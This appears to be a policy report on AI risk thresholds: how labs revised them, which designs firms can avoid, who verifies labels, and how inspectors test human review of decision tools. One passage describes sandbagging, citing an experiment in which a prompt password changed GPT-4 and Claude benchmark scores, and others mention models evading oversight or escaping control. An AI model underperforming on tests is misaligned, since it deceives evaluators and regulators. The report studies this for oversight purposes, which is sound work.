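Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that somebody else could verify or disprove. A reviewer can judge whether a company's argument is convincing, but can't audit it the way an accountant audits a balance sheet.

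### Did the thresholds move?

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research several times as its models came closer to it.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Splits it into automating entry-level research work and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Rewrites the policy, with a threshold of two years' progress in one |
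| April 2026 | Specifies that overall progress must double, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Specifies that a constant or slowing pace doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

Anthropic published the February rewrite of its policy two weeks after admitting that it could not easily rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the entry-level threshold. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic writes that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible. The company has since clarified the policy twice, and both times it chose the interpretation that makes a threshold harder for a model to reach.

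The July change matters when AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year and a chip shortage would have cut it to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since they fit two years of threefold growth into one (3 × 3 = 9), but the pace is no faster than before, so Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed. It argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may well stay steady if the same forces keep offsetting each other.

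That argument is reasonable, and the company recorded the changes in a public log. But if a model is the only thing preventing a slump at a company, it is also doing much of the company's research. Progress could speed up suddenly if the chip shortage ended, and the threshold would give no warning before then.

Anthropic also revised its higher biology threshold on 26 May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". In March 2025, the threshold was a model that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by state programmes with moderate resources. Under the current wording, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for rare experts. Within two months of the revision, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced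 threat actors".

That description sounds closer to the 2025 wording than to the current one, so the revision may have affected the result. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to keep the model below it. Companies learn most about a threshold when a model is near it, which is also when they have most to gain from moving it. A company could address that suspicion by publishing its verdict under both the old and new wording whenever it changes a threshold.

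In other changes, laboratories have both removed and added lower risk levels. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk in April 2025 to focus on whether risks reached High or Critical. That gave outsiders less warning that a model was approaching those levels. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its critical levels to the threats that need the strictest treatment, but in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for biology and for models that might evade oversight. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this was the framework's only update without a press release.

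Google's alert thresholds, which it sets a little below the critical levels, are easier to change. When a model reaches one, Google may raise the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but an outsider who sees only the new threshold can't tell whether Google corrected that mistake or dismissed a valid warning.

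### When companies choose the stricter label

Several developers have rated their own models as dangerous, so they do not always want the lowest label. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biology in July 2025. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that by December OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High for cybersecurity. Its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

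Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached its lower biology threshold but not its higher one, and did the same with Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below the higher threshold.

The clearest case is in cybersecurity, where OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not "rule out" Critical capability, the top level in its framework. It had rated earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol High. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, although it had tested them with their safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error had given them some extra access.

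A stricter label is less of a burden for a company that already has the safeguards. Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 in 2025, so putting Opus 5.5 in the same class mostly meant keeping them. A company can still release a model with the stricter label, since both Astra models are available to the public. A company may also benefit from telling customers and investors that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous, though there is no evidence that this motivated either company.

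Automated AI research is a harder test of whether a company will choose the stricter label. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold for it calls for far-reaching security projects, logs of all critical AI development and external review. If the company also had clear evidence that it was well ahead of its competitors, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained. Anthropic has given models the stricter label for biology when it was in doubt, but has not yet done so for AI research.

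## Which threshold designs are hardest to avoid?

Lawmakers and laboratories set thresholds in five main ways: by a list of uses, by a system's influence on decisions, by training compute, by the size of the company, or by what a model can do. A good threshold is easy for outsiders to check, is hard for firms to avoid, and does not cover harmless systems. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured how the five designs compare.

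| Design | Ease of checking | Ease of avoiding | Harmless systems caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of uses | Fairly easy, from sales material and screens | Easy if the provider's stated purpose decides | Many, because a listed use includes routine tasks |
| Influence test | Hard, because the deployer holds the evidence | Easy under "solely", harder under a broad test | Few under a narrow test, many under a broad one |
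| Compute | Moderate, from chips and training records | Moderate, and easier as small models improve | More each year, as ordinary models pass the line |
| Company size | Easy, from audited accounts | Hard for a large company | All the harmless work of large companies |
| Capability | Hard, because results need interpreting | Easy if the developer runs the tests | Few |

Company size scores best on the first two measures, but it is only loosely related to danger. A capability threshold is the most closely related, but it gives developers a reason not to investigate dangerous properties that would trigger the law, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

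A developer that does run tests can still choose benchmarks on which its model looks ordinary. It could also train the model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned GPT-4 and Claude so that a password in the prompt changed their benchmark scores, and compare this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced cars' emissions during testing. Rigging a legally required test would probably be unlawful, but choosing a favourable benchmark might not be.

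A list of uses can cover far too much if lawmakers combine it with a loose test of the AI's influence. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have covered AI with a "material impact" on access to jobs and services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They concede that judges might have rejected this result as absurd.

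### Why firms stop just below a line

Economists call a threshold a notch if crossing it by a small amount brings a large cost. Suppose a law's heavier duties begin at 500 million dollars of revenue and cost 5 million a year, and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. If its revenue grows from 499 to 510 million, it keeps 2.2 million more but pays 5 million for compliance. It needs about 25 million in extra revenue to break even, so a company that would otherwise end up between 500 and 525 million makes more money by staying just under 500 million.

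On a gradual scale, the duties might cost one cent for each dollar of revenue above 500 million. A company with revenue of 510 million would pay 100,000 dollars on the extra 10 million, and no company would lose money by growing.

Many duties are hard to phase in smoothly. A company can't usefully publish a third of a safety framework, for example. Lawmakers can use several smaller steps instead, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance describes as setting tiers by developer size. Suppose lawmakers replace a single step that adds 5 million dollars in compliance costs with five steps that add 1 million each, and getting below any one step costs 2 million in legal fees and redesign. A company would save money by avoiding the single step, but not by avoiding any one of the smaller steps. Smaller steps work less well against relabelling, because a word like "preparatory"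 can move a system from the top of the scale to the bottom at once.

Good evidence from other fields shows that notches change behaviour. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Kleven and Waseem found that Pakistani taxpayers' incomes bunched just below the points where the tax rate jumps. This resembles relabelling, because declared income depends partly on how people choose to report it. But bunching shows up clearly in tax data because many thousands of people pay income tax. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the AI frontier, too few for a regulator to find a pattern.

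Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that French firms cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour laws begin to apply. An AI law based on company size could have the same effect on slow-growing firms, but probably not on the leading laboratories. A company whose revenue doubles every year grows from 500 to 525 million in under four weeks, and it would be foolish to stop growing to save 5 million.

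The closest parallel to a compute threshold is Japan's fuel-economy rules, which set easier targets for heavier vehicles, in steps. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that carmakers adjusted vehicles' weight to qualify for easier targets, although regulators weren't trying to change weight. Similarly, a developer can replace training compute with distillation or longer reasoning and keep an equally capable model below the threshold. It can also change its plans faster than a carmaker can redesign a car.

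A product can also carry different labels under different laws. Chrysler wanted its 2001 car to count as a light truck under environmental rules but not under import rules, which taxed light trucks. According to Yew and colleagues, the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars, then removed the rear seats so that they counted as trucks again. An AI company could likewise describe a product as a narrow tool to one authority and a general-purpose model to another, unless the authorities share information.

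### Looking past the stated purpose

One remedy is to judge a system by its effect on people, as the EU's Court of Justice did in SCHUFA. But a provider has to classify its product before selling it, and the effects appear only afterwards and depend on how customers use it. A vendor with 50 customers might find that its tool is advisory at 30 of them and decisive at the other 20. Lawmakers can get part of the benefit by looking at the tool's output, such as whether it scores people, because the provider knows that from the start.

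If a rule counts foreseeable uses, a vendor cannot avoid it just by never mentioning hiring. But the developer of a general-purpose assistant can foresee nearly every use, including hiring, lending and diagnosis, so the rule could put almost any such product in the strictest class. Lawmakers could instead count only the uses that a provider promotes, designs for or knows about from its customers. That would be fairer, but it would give providers a reason not to find out what their customers do.

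A presumption of coverage puts the burden of proof on the company, which usually holds the evidence. Colorado's draft rules presume that a score influenced an outcome if the two are consistent, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The drawback is that honest firms must pay to prove that their products are harmless. This costs them least when the law specifies in advance which records count as proof.

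Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

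Officials would have to prove the case for a ban, even though the developer knows the model best. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Still, a ban can destroy a product, so requiring the government to prove its case is easier to justify for a ban than for a duty to keep records or run tests.

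### Split systems and general clauses

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that firms will break up or rebrand high-risk systems to stay below fixed thresholds. Paz offers no data, but firms do have an incentive to do this, and the European Commission responds to it in its draft guidelines by assessing connected systems together.

The same approach could apply to frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that hundreds of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, although each took little compute to train. They also describe a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons but works with a weaker model that has it. A law that assesses each model separately could miss the danger they pose together.

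A rule that counts connected components as one system needs a limit, because most business software exchanges data with other software. If an employer connects one company's CV converter to another company's ranking tool, neither vendor designed the combination. A workable rule would treat components as one system if a single firm designed or sold them to work together, and would otherwise hold whoever connected them responsible.

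Many countries' tax laws contain a broader remedy, a general anti-avoidance clause that lets the authority disregard an arrangement if a main purpose is to escape tax and it defeats the aim of the law. A similar clause for AI could let an authority disregard the recruiter's confirmation button, even if no specific rule covered it. The AI Act's fine for circumvention applies only to providers whose classification is wrong, but a general clause would also apply to those that found a class that technically fits.

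Such a clause makes the law less predictable, because a company can follow every written rule and still lose if an official suspects its motive. It might also deter changes that regulators want, such as dropping employee data from shift-planning software so that it falls into a lower class. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes sometimes lead to socially beneficial innovation. The clause should therefore depend first on whether the arrangement changed anything for the people affected, and second on the company's motive.

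Authorities could reduce the uncertainty by giving advance rulings, as many tax authorities do. A vendor would describe its product and receive a ruling it could rely on. Because the ruling would depend on the vendor's own description, it should lapse if the vendor left out something important.

### Several criteria and safety margins

Using several criteria can make a threshold harder or easier to avoid, depending on how they are combined. Suppose a developer has an independent 30% chance of escaping each of two criteria. If the law covers models that meet either criterion, the developer must escape both, and has a 9% chance of doing so. If the law covers only models that meet both, escaping one is enough, and the chance rises to 51%.

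California's heavier duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, so they are easier to avoid because a developer only has to stay below one of the two thresholds. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also set two conditions: more than 10^26 operations and at least 100 million dollars in training compute. Lawmakers added the cost condition because compute was getting cheaper, and the operations threshold alone would have covered more and more ordinary models.

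If each of two independent criteria wrongly covers 10% of harmless models, a law that applies when a model meets either one covers 19% of them, while a law that requires both covers only 1%. An "either" rule therefore suits light duties, such as notifying a regulator, better than expensive ones.

For capability thresholds, a company can begin its precautions some distance below the line. The margin has to cover test error and the time it takes to build safeguards. Suppose a dangerous ability begins at 60 points on some scale, tests can understate a model's ability by 10 points, scores rise by 5 points a month and the safeguards take three months. The company should start at

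60 − 10 − (3 × 5) = 35 points.

If scores rise by 10 points a month, the margin should start at 20. When progress is fast, a proper margin covers many models that aren't yet dangerous, so the company pays for precautions that may prove unnecessary. This gives it a reason to shrink the margin, which is easier than moving the main threshold because fewer people are watching. An outside body could set the margin, or the company could at least be required to get that body's approval for any reduction.

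### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier rules to depend mainly on the company rather than the model. Their sample law covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to banking, where products change quickly and a failure in the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug, by contrast, usually stays the same after the regulator approves it.

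This design makes labels such as "minor update" and "internal model" much less useful for avoiding regulation. The rules could require a covered developer to report regularly on new capabilities in any model it trains, stores or uses. They could also require it to disclose major decisions between reports, whether they concern what it calls a new model, a change to an old one or a new training method. The rules could extend beyond models, for example to how the company protects valuable algorithms from theft.

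A spending threshold also covers new laboratories that have billions from investors but little revenue. Such laboratories can escape California's heavier duties. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have left the same gap because, according to ArcaMax, it required public safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue.

A company could try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, as with common control tests in banking, and that tricks by so few companies would be obvious. This is persuasive about subsidiaries, but less so about how a company classifies its spending. Their sample definition counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities. A company that spends 1.3 billion could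 label 400 million of it as narrow robotics research and report 900 million. The word "foreseeable" would help an auditor object, but they would still have to argue over how the company labels research in its accounts.

The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models from small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that for risks behind the frontier "we do not have any very good answer", though they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Their proposal also deliberately leaves out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, so it would not help an applicant rejected by a ten-person start-up's software.

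The choice of companies is still unsettled in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, lists it among the first design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### Who checks the label?

Even when a threshold is well written, someone has to decide which side of it a system falls on. Yew and colleagues argue that self-assessment gives firms some of their freedom to choose a system's category, and suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third parties to assess risk. They note that the AI Act limits the role of outside certifiers for now because those certifiers have too little experience.

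A cheaper measure is a public register that includes vendors' reasons for claiming an exemption. The EU's register no longer includes them for systems exempt under the Article 6(3) filter. Vendors would probably answer an open question with standard phrases from their lawyers. Yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the system score or rank people?", would work better because a customer can compare the answer with what the system shows on screen, and an authority can easily prove that an answer was false. A register would still miss vendors who never register because they claim their product has no listed use.

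Outside evaluators also need to be independent of the company that pays them. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". That rules out a bonus for a favourable verdict, but a laboratory could still hire a more lenient firm the following year. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluators and collecting the fees itself.

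Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer a market in verification. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted in Capitol Releases, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". This could work for common harms such as fraud, but it would work badly for rare disasters, because a careless verifier could keep a perfect record by luck. If it approved 100 models that each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 37% chance that none of them did.

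Of the three federal bills of late 2026, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. These evaluators would test models before any deployment, internal or external, so a company could not avoid testing by calling a model "internal only". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also wants the law to require independent monitors inside companies.

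Evaluators inside a company see much more than outsiders do, but they may come to share its views or hope for a job there. The government would have to recruit people whom the laboratories can pay far more. Regularly rotating evaluators and limiting their later employment would help keep them independent, but would make recruitment even harder. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

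An evaluator can do little if the company sets the threshold and can move it. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. ARI claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. That is an advocate's description, but several laboratories have changed their thresholds. Officials, however, may be slow to update government standards when a test stops being useful.

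### Penalties and whistleblowers

The cost model for relabelling shows how large a fine has to be. With compliance costs C of 400,000 euros, relabelling costs R of 50,000 and a chance p of detection, the fine must exceed

(C − R)/p − C

to make relabelling unprofitable for a provider that must also comply once caught. At a 10% chance of detection, that is 3.1 million euros. If the chance doubles to 20%, it falls to 1.35 million. Better detection is therefore a good substitute for very large fines, which would be harsh on firms that misread an unclear rule. Authorities could keep the largest fines for providers that hid a function or gave false answers.

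Protecting whistleblowers is one of the cheapest ways to improve detection. An employee who was present when the company chose the word "preparatory" knows things that an inspector would take months to find. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the June draft included whistleblower protections, but PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft left most deployers outside its direct scope. This matters because a deployer's own recruiters may be the only people who know that nobody reads the CVs. Protection also helps less in a firm of six people, where the manager can guess who complained.

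The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability for harm is hard to escape by relabelling, since the victim's loss is the same whether the developer called the model a product or an experiment. But liability applies only after the harm has happened, and a small developer may not have the money to pay.

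### What does a stricter threshold cost?

Suppose a market has 1,000 AI tools, of which 100 are risky and 900 modest. A threshold based on stated purpose covers 40 of the risky tools and 50 of the modest ones. A broad presumption covers 95 risky tools and 300 modest ones, an increase of 55 and 250. If full compliance costs 216,000 euros per tool, the low estimate for a small company, the additional modest tools cost 54 million euros in total, or nearly 1 million for each additional risky tool covered.

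If the vendor of a modest tool can rebut the presumption for 20,000 euros, the extra burden falls to 5 million euros, or about 91,000 euros per additional risky tool. These figures are invented, but they show that a broad threshold can be affordable if vendors of modest tools can rebut the presumption cheaply. For a small firm, that might mean a short form with worked examples and an answer within a month.

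Vendors that remove a regulated function also need to be released promptly from the duties attached to it. The law should encourage a vendor to remove scoring from its recruitment software and sell only a file converter. If the vendor would still face the same duties, or wait a year to learn whether it does, it has little reason to make the change. Uncertainty also favours large companies, which can afford lawyers to argue about a vague standard.

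For software that evaluates people, the best compromise seems to be a list of uses combined with a presumption that software is covered if it produces visible outputs, such as scores and recommendations. A vendor can hardly hide a score from its own customers, though it can escape the presumption by removing the score. For frontier models, a threshold based on company spending is harder to avoid than one based on compute, but regulators would still need the power to designate a dangerous model from a small developer.

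## How can an inspector or buyer test whether a system only advises?

An inspector can test whether a system only advises in four steps, starting with the easiest: read the documents, trace how cases move through the office, check reviewers' working conditions, and measure the tool's influence on decisions. A buyer can follow the same steps but will need a pilot for the last one, because a tool's influence depends on the staff who use it.

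An inspector or buyer can't rely on a deployer's own view of its tool alone. Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers talked to the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, about automated hiring. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most thought their tools only supported decisions, but in practice they were using them to make solely automated decisions. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* says this was not an audit, so the findings may not represent employers in general.

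### Compare the label with the other documents

The inspector starts with the legal description, such as a provider's written assessment under the Article 6(3) filter, and compares it with the sales material, contract, screens and training. The most useful passages are promises that make sense only if nobody reviews the cases. Suppose the provider of the applicant scorer promises in a brochure to cut screening time by 95%. If recruiters used to spend four minutes on each CV, they would now spend 12 seconds, which is too short for the individual review the provider claims in the legal description.

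The inspector should check in the interface what happens if the reviewer does nothing, and whether disagreeing with the system takes more work than agreeing. If a reviewer can confirm a recommended rejection with one click but must write an explanation to reverse it, the design encourages agreement, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

Documents can disprove an advisory label but can't confirm one, because training material shows only what staff are supposed to do. In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on "green" candidates and only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

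### Follow a low-ranked case

The inspector next picks a case that the tool ranked low and traces it from arrival to decision, noting at each stage what the tool produced, who saw it and what happened by default. Harm may occur before anyone looks at the case. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a fine announced in October 2026 over drivers whose accounts Uber's system had automatically deactivated for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The drivers lost income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated, and a later review could not have prevented that loss. Uber has appealed.

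Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person must be involved in every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), the Dutch data-protection authority, set a similar condition for systems that select people as risks. Those people may face serious consequences only after meaningful human intervention. The Dutch tax office, Belastingdienst, acknowledged the authority's concern that such intervention did not always happen, or that the office could not yet prove it did.

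Some filters don't need this scrutiny. ICO's *Key findings* says that a yes-or-no question about the legal right to work isn't a decision by the system because it enforces a fixed rule. The same page describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Low-ranked applications are most likely to go unread under workloads like this.

For such a company, the inspector should ask what share of applications recruiters opened in each score band, because an average across all applications would hide differences between bands. If recruiters opened 95% of the 1,000 highest-scoring applications but only 2% of the 5,000 lowest-scoring ones, the tool is in effect deciding about the low scorers, even though it only advises on the high scorers.

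The company may reply that recruiters would have rejected the low-scoring applicants anyway. It could test this by picking 200 of them at random, removing their scores and mixing their files into the pile that recruiters read. If recruiters shortlist 30 of the 200, or 15%, they would probably have shortlisted about 750 of the 5,000 low-scoring applicants had they read every application.

### Check what reviewers are able to do

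Time is the easiest condition to check. If two recruiters have 30 hours each for those 10,000 applications, they have 21.6 seconds per application, so the inspector can tell without an experiment that they can't read them all.

The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), suggests capping reviewers' workload per shift and giving them no other tasks during oversight. It also suggests that reviewers be able to halt the whole system without risking reprisals, and that more than one person independently review high-stakes decisions.

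Reviewers need information beyond the system's score. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the Dutch guidance requires them to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm doesn't use. An inspector can sit beside a reviewer and check whether this information is on the screen, a few clicks away or in another department.

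A job description can easily grant authority that reviewers aren't free to use, so the inspector should also ask them, without their managers present, when they last overruled the tool and what happened afterwards. The inspector should ask about targets too, because staff who risk discipline for departing from a prediction, as naviHealth's staff reportedly did, have less freedom than their job descriptions suggest.

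The EDPS suggests tracking the override rate and the rate at which reviewers detect errors. A target for overrides would be a mistake, because staff could meet it by reversing correct outputs. Managers may also want the override rate to look low, since the EDPS regards a system that frequently needs human intervention as unfit for use. The error-detection rate is harder to distort in either direction, but measuring it requires someone to find out which outputs were wrong.

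### Measure the influence

A tool's influence is how much more often people in comparable cases receive an adverse decision when the tool advises against them than when it doesn't. If recruiters reject 70% of low-scoring applicants and 40% of comparable high-scoring applicants, the influence is 30 percentage points.

The raw gap in a company's records usually overstates this influence, because recruiters would have rejected many of the low-scoring applicants even without seeing a score. Three measurements can help, but only the second and third address this overstatement.

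### Split the override rate

If experts re-examine some of the cases, the inspector can compare how often staff overruled the tool when it was right and when it was wrong. Suppose staff handled 1,000 cases and overruled the tool in 50. A panel of experts re-examines all 50, plus a random sample of 190 from the 950 cases where staff followed the tool. The panel must not see the tool's output, or the experts may defer to the tool too.

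The panel finds that the tool was wrong in 30 of the 50 overruled cases and 14 of the 190 others. At the second rate, the tool was wrong in about 70 of the 950 cases staff did not overrule, so it made about 100 errors in total and staff caught about 30% of them. Staff also reversed 20 of the roughly 900 correct outputs, or 2.2%. An inspector who examined only the overrides would have seen that staff were usually right to disagree, but would have missed the 70 or so errors they let through.

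This method uses existing records, so it doesn't disturb live cases. But it can't show what staff would have decided without the tool, and in hiring the "right answer" is just another group's opinion.

### Hide the output at random

An employer can find out what people would decide without the tool by hiding its output in randomly selected cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues did this with a judge in the Dane County bail trial. Their paper *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports the counts behind these percentages.

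| Tool's recommendation | Judge imposed cash bail, recommendation hidden | Judge imposed cash bail, recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Release without cash bail | 14.9% | 11.4% |

When the judge could see the tool's recommendation, the judge imposed cash bail about 40 percentage points more often in cases where the tool advised it than in cases where it didn't. When the judge couldn't see the recommendation, the gap was still 28 points, because judge and tool often agreed. The tool's influence was therefore about 12 points. This figure adds how much the tool increased the use of bail when it advised it to how much it reduced the use of bail when it didn't, and assumes that the judge would respond similarly in both sets of cases.

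The overall share of defendants who got cash bail rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%, because the two effects nearly cancelled out. An inspector who compared only the totals would have concluded that the tool had no influence.

Even with 1,891 cases, the 95% interval for the influence runs from roughly 3 to 20 points. A small employer could detect a tool that decides nearly everything, but probably not one with this modest an influence. The result is consistent with *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), which concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

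The same design can show whether the tool's influence improves decisions, even though nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Suppose a judge handles two random groups of 1,000 defendants. Without the tool, the judge releases 750, of whom 150 reoffend and 600 don't. With it, the judge releases 730, of whom 140 reoffend and 590 don't. Because the groups are random, about the same number in each would reoffend if released. The tool therefore prevented 10 mistaken releases but led the judge to detain 10 more people who wouldn't have reoffended, leaving the total number of errors unchanged. In the real trial, the tool had some influence on the judge's decisions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in their accuracy.

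Hiding the output case by case is better than hiding it from some reviewers and not others, because one unusually strict recruiter could distort a comparison between small groups of staff. Reviewers who have used the tool for years may also have learned to predict its output, which would make its influence look smaller. If the tool determines which cases reach the reviewer, hiding the score from the reviewer doesn't measure that earlier effect, so the employer would have to randomise the selection as well, as in the test with 200 low-ranked applicants.

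### Plant known errors

The most direct way for an inspector to test whether reviewers catch mistakes is to give them fictional applications with clearly wrong scores, such as 20 out of 100 for a well-qualified candidate. Each file must contain enough information to show that the score is wrong. Otherwise, reviewers could miss the mistake even if they read the file carefully.

Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, a rate of 30%. The 95% margin is

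1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.127

so the true rate is probably between 17% and 43%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way takes about 320 planted errors. If an office handles 200 cases a day and 3% of them are planted errors, that takes nearly eleven weeks.

A buyer can still draw some conclusions from fifty errors. In the earlier arithmetic, where the tool was wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers wrongly reversed 2% of its correct outputs, reviewers had to catch 68% of the tool's errors to halve the total. The top of the interval is only 43%, so under those conditions the buyer can reject a vendor's claim that review halves the errors. But the buyer can't quite rule out that reviewers catch less than the 18% needed to break even, in which case review would add more errors than it removes.

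The calculation assumes that the 50 results are independent. They may not be if five reviewers each saw ten of the errors, because one careless reviewer could miss most of their ten. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person, 50 tests give about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the interval widens to 12% to 48%.

The inspector should also include fictional cases with correct scores, to see how often reviewers reverse good advice. To measure the score's influence directly, the inspector can show half the reviewers a fictional file with a low score and the other half the same file with a high score. Apart from chance, any difference in rejections must come from the score.

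The simplest way to protect real people is to make every test case fictional or a disguised copy of a closed case. The software should block any letter, payment or rejection that a test case would trigger, tell the reviewer afterwards that the case was a test, and keep it out of the data used to retrain the tool. Managers should also reduce the day's workload so that test cases don't take time from real ones.

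### What airports have learned

Airports have used planted errors for years. Their X-ray systems project images of guns, knives and bombs onto passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. When a screener spots a planted item, the system reveals it and the screener examines the bag again without it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport.

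That second look works for luggage, but showing a false score for a real job applicant and then correcting it would be risky, because the first score might still influence the recruiter's opinion.

Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in covert tests, where people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Separating stronger from weaker screeners with the minimum recommended reliability took about 100 images per screener, and justifying consequences for an individual took more. Ten planted errors are therefore too few for a manager to discipline a recruiter who misses seven of them.

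But screeners found a larger share of the planted items than of the real ones in the covert tests, where they found 79% on average. Some planted images were probably too easy. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some look artificial, which could undermine the test. Planting items also makes them more common, and people are better at finding things they see often. An inspector who plants errors in 3% of cases may overestimate how well reviewers catch a tool's own errors if those occur in only 0.1%.

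The X-ray machines in the airport study had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners were searching for threats themselves rather than deciding whether to overrule a machine's advice. Their results show that planted tests can work in a busy workplace, but are weak evidence of how many wrong scores a recruiter would catch.

### When staff know about the test

People tend to work more carefully when someone is watching. The airport screeners knew the system monitored them, and a recruiter who knows an inspector has planted errors this week will probably look harder for them. The measured catch rate is then closer to the office's best performance than to its usual one.

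Old records can show whether staff review cases more carefully during an inspection, because staff can't redo last month's reviews. If recruiters took 20 seconds per case in the month before the inspection and 90 seconds during it, the test measured more careful review than applicants normally get. Testing throughout the year, and telling staff that tests will happen but not when, would also make it harder for them to behave well only for the inspection.

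The EDPS recommends regularly introducing anomalies, provided this doesn't harm individuals or reviewers' performance, and sampling decision logs, for example 10% of them. It also recommends reassessing oversight whenever the system is updated. Test results therefore go out of date, especially when vendors change the model every few weeks.

### How much influence is too much?

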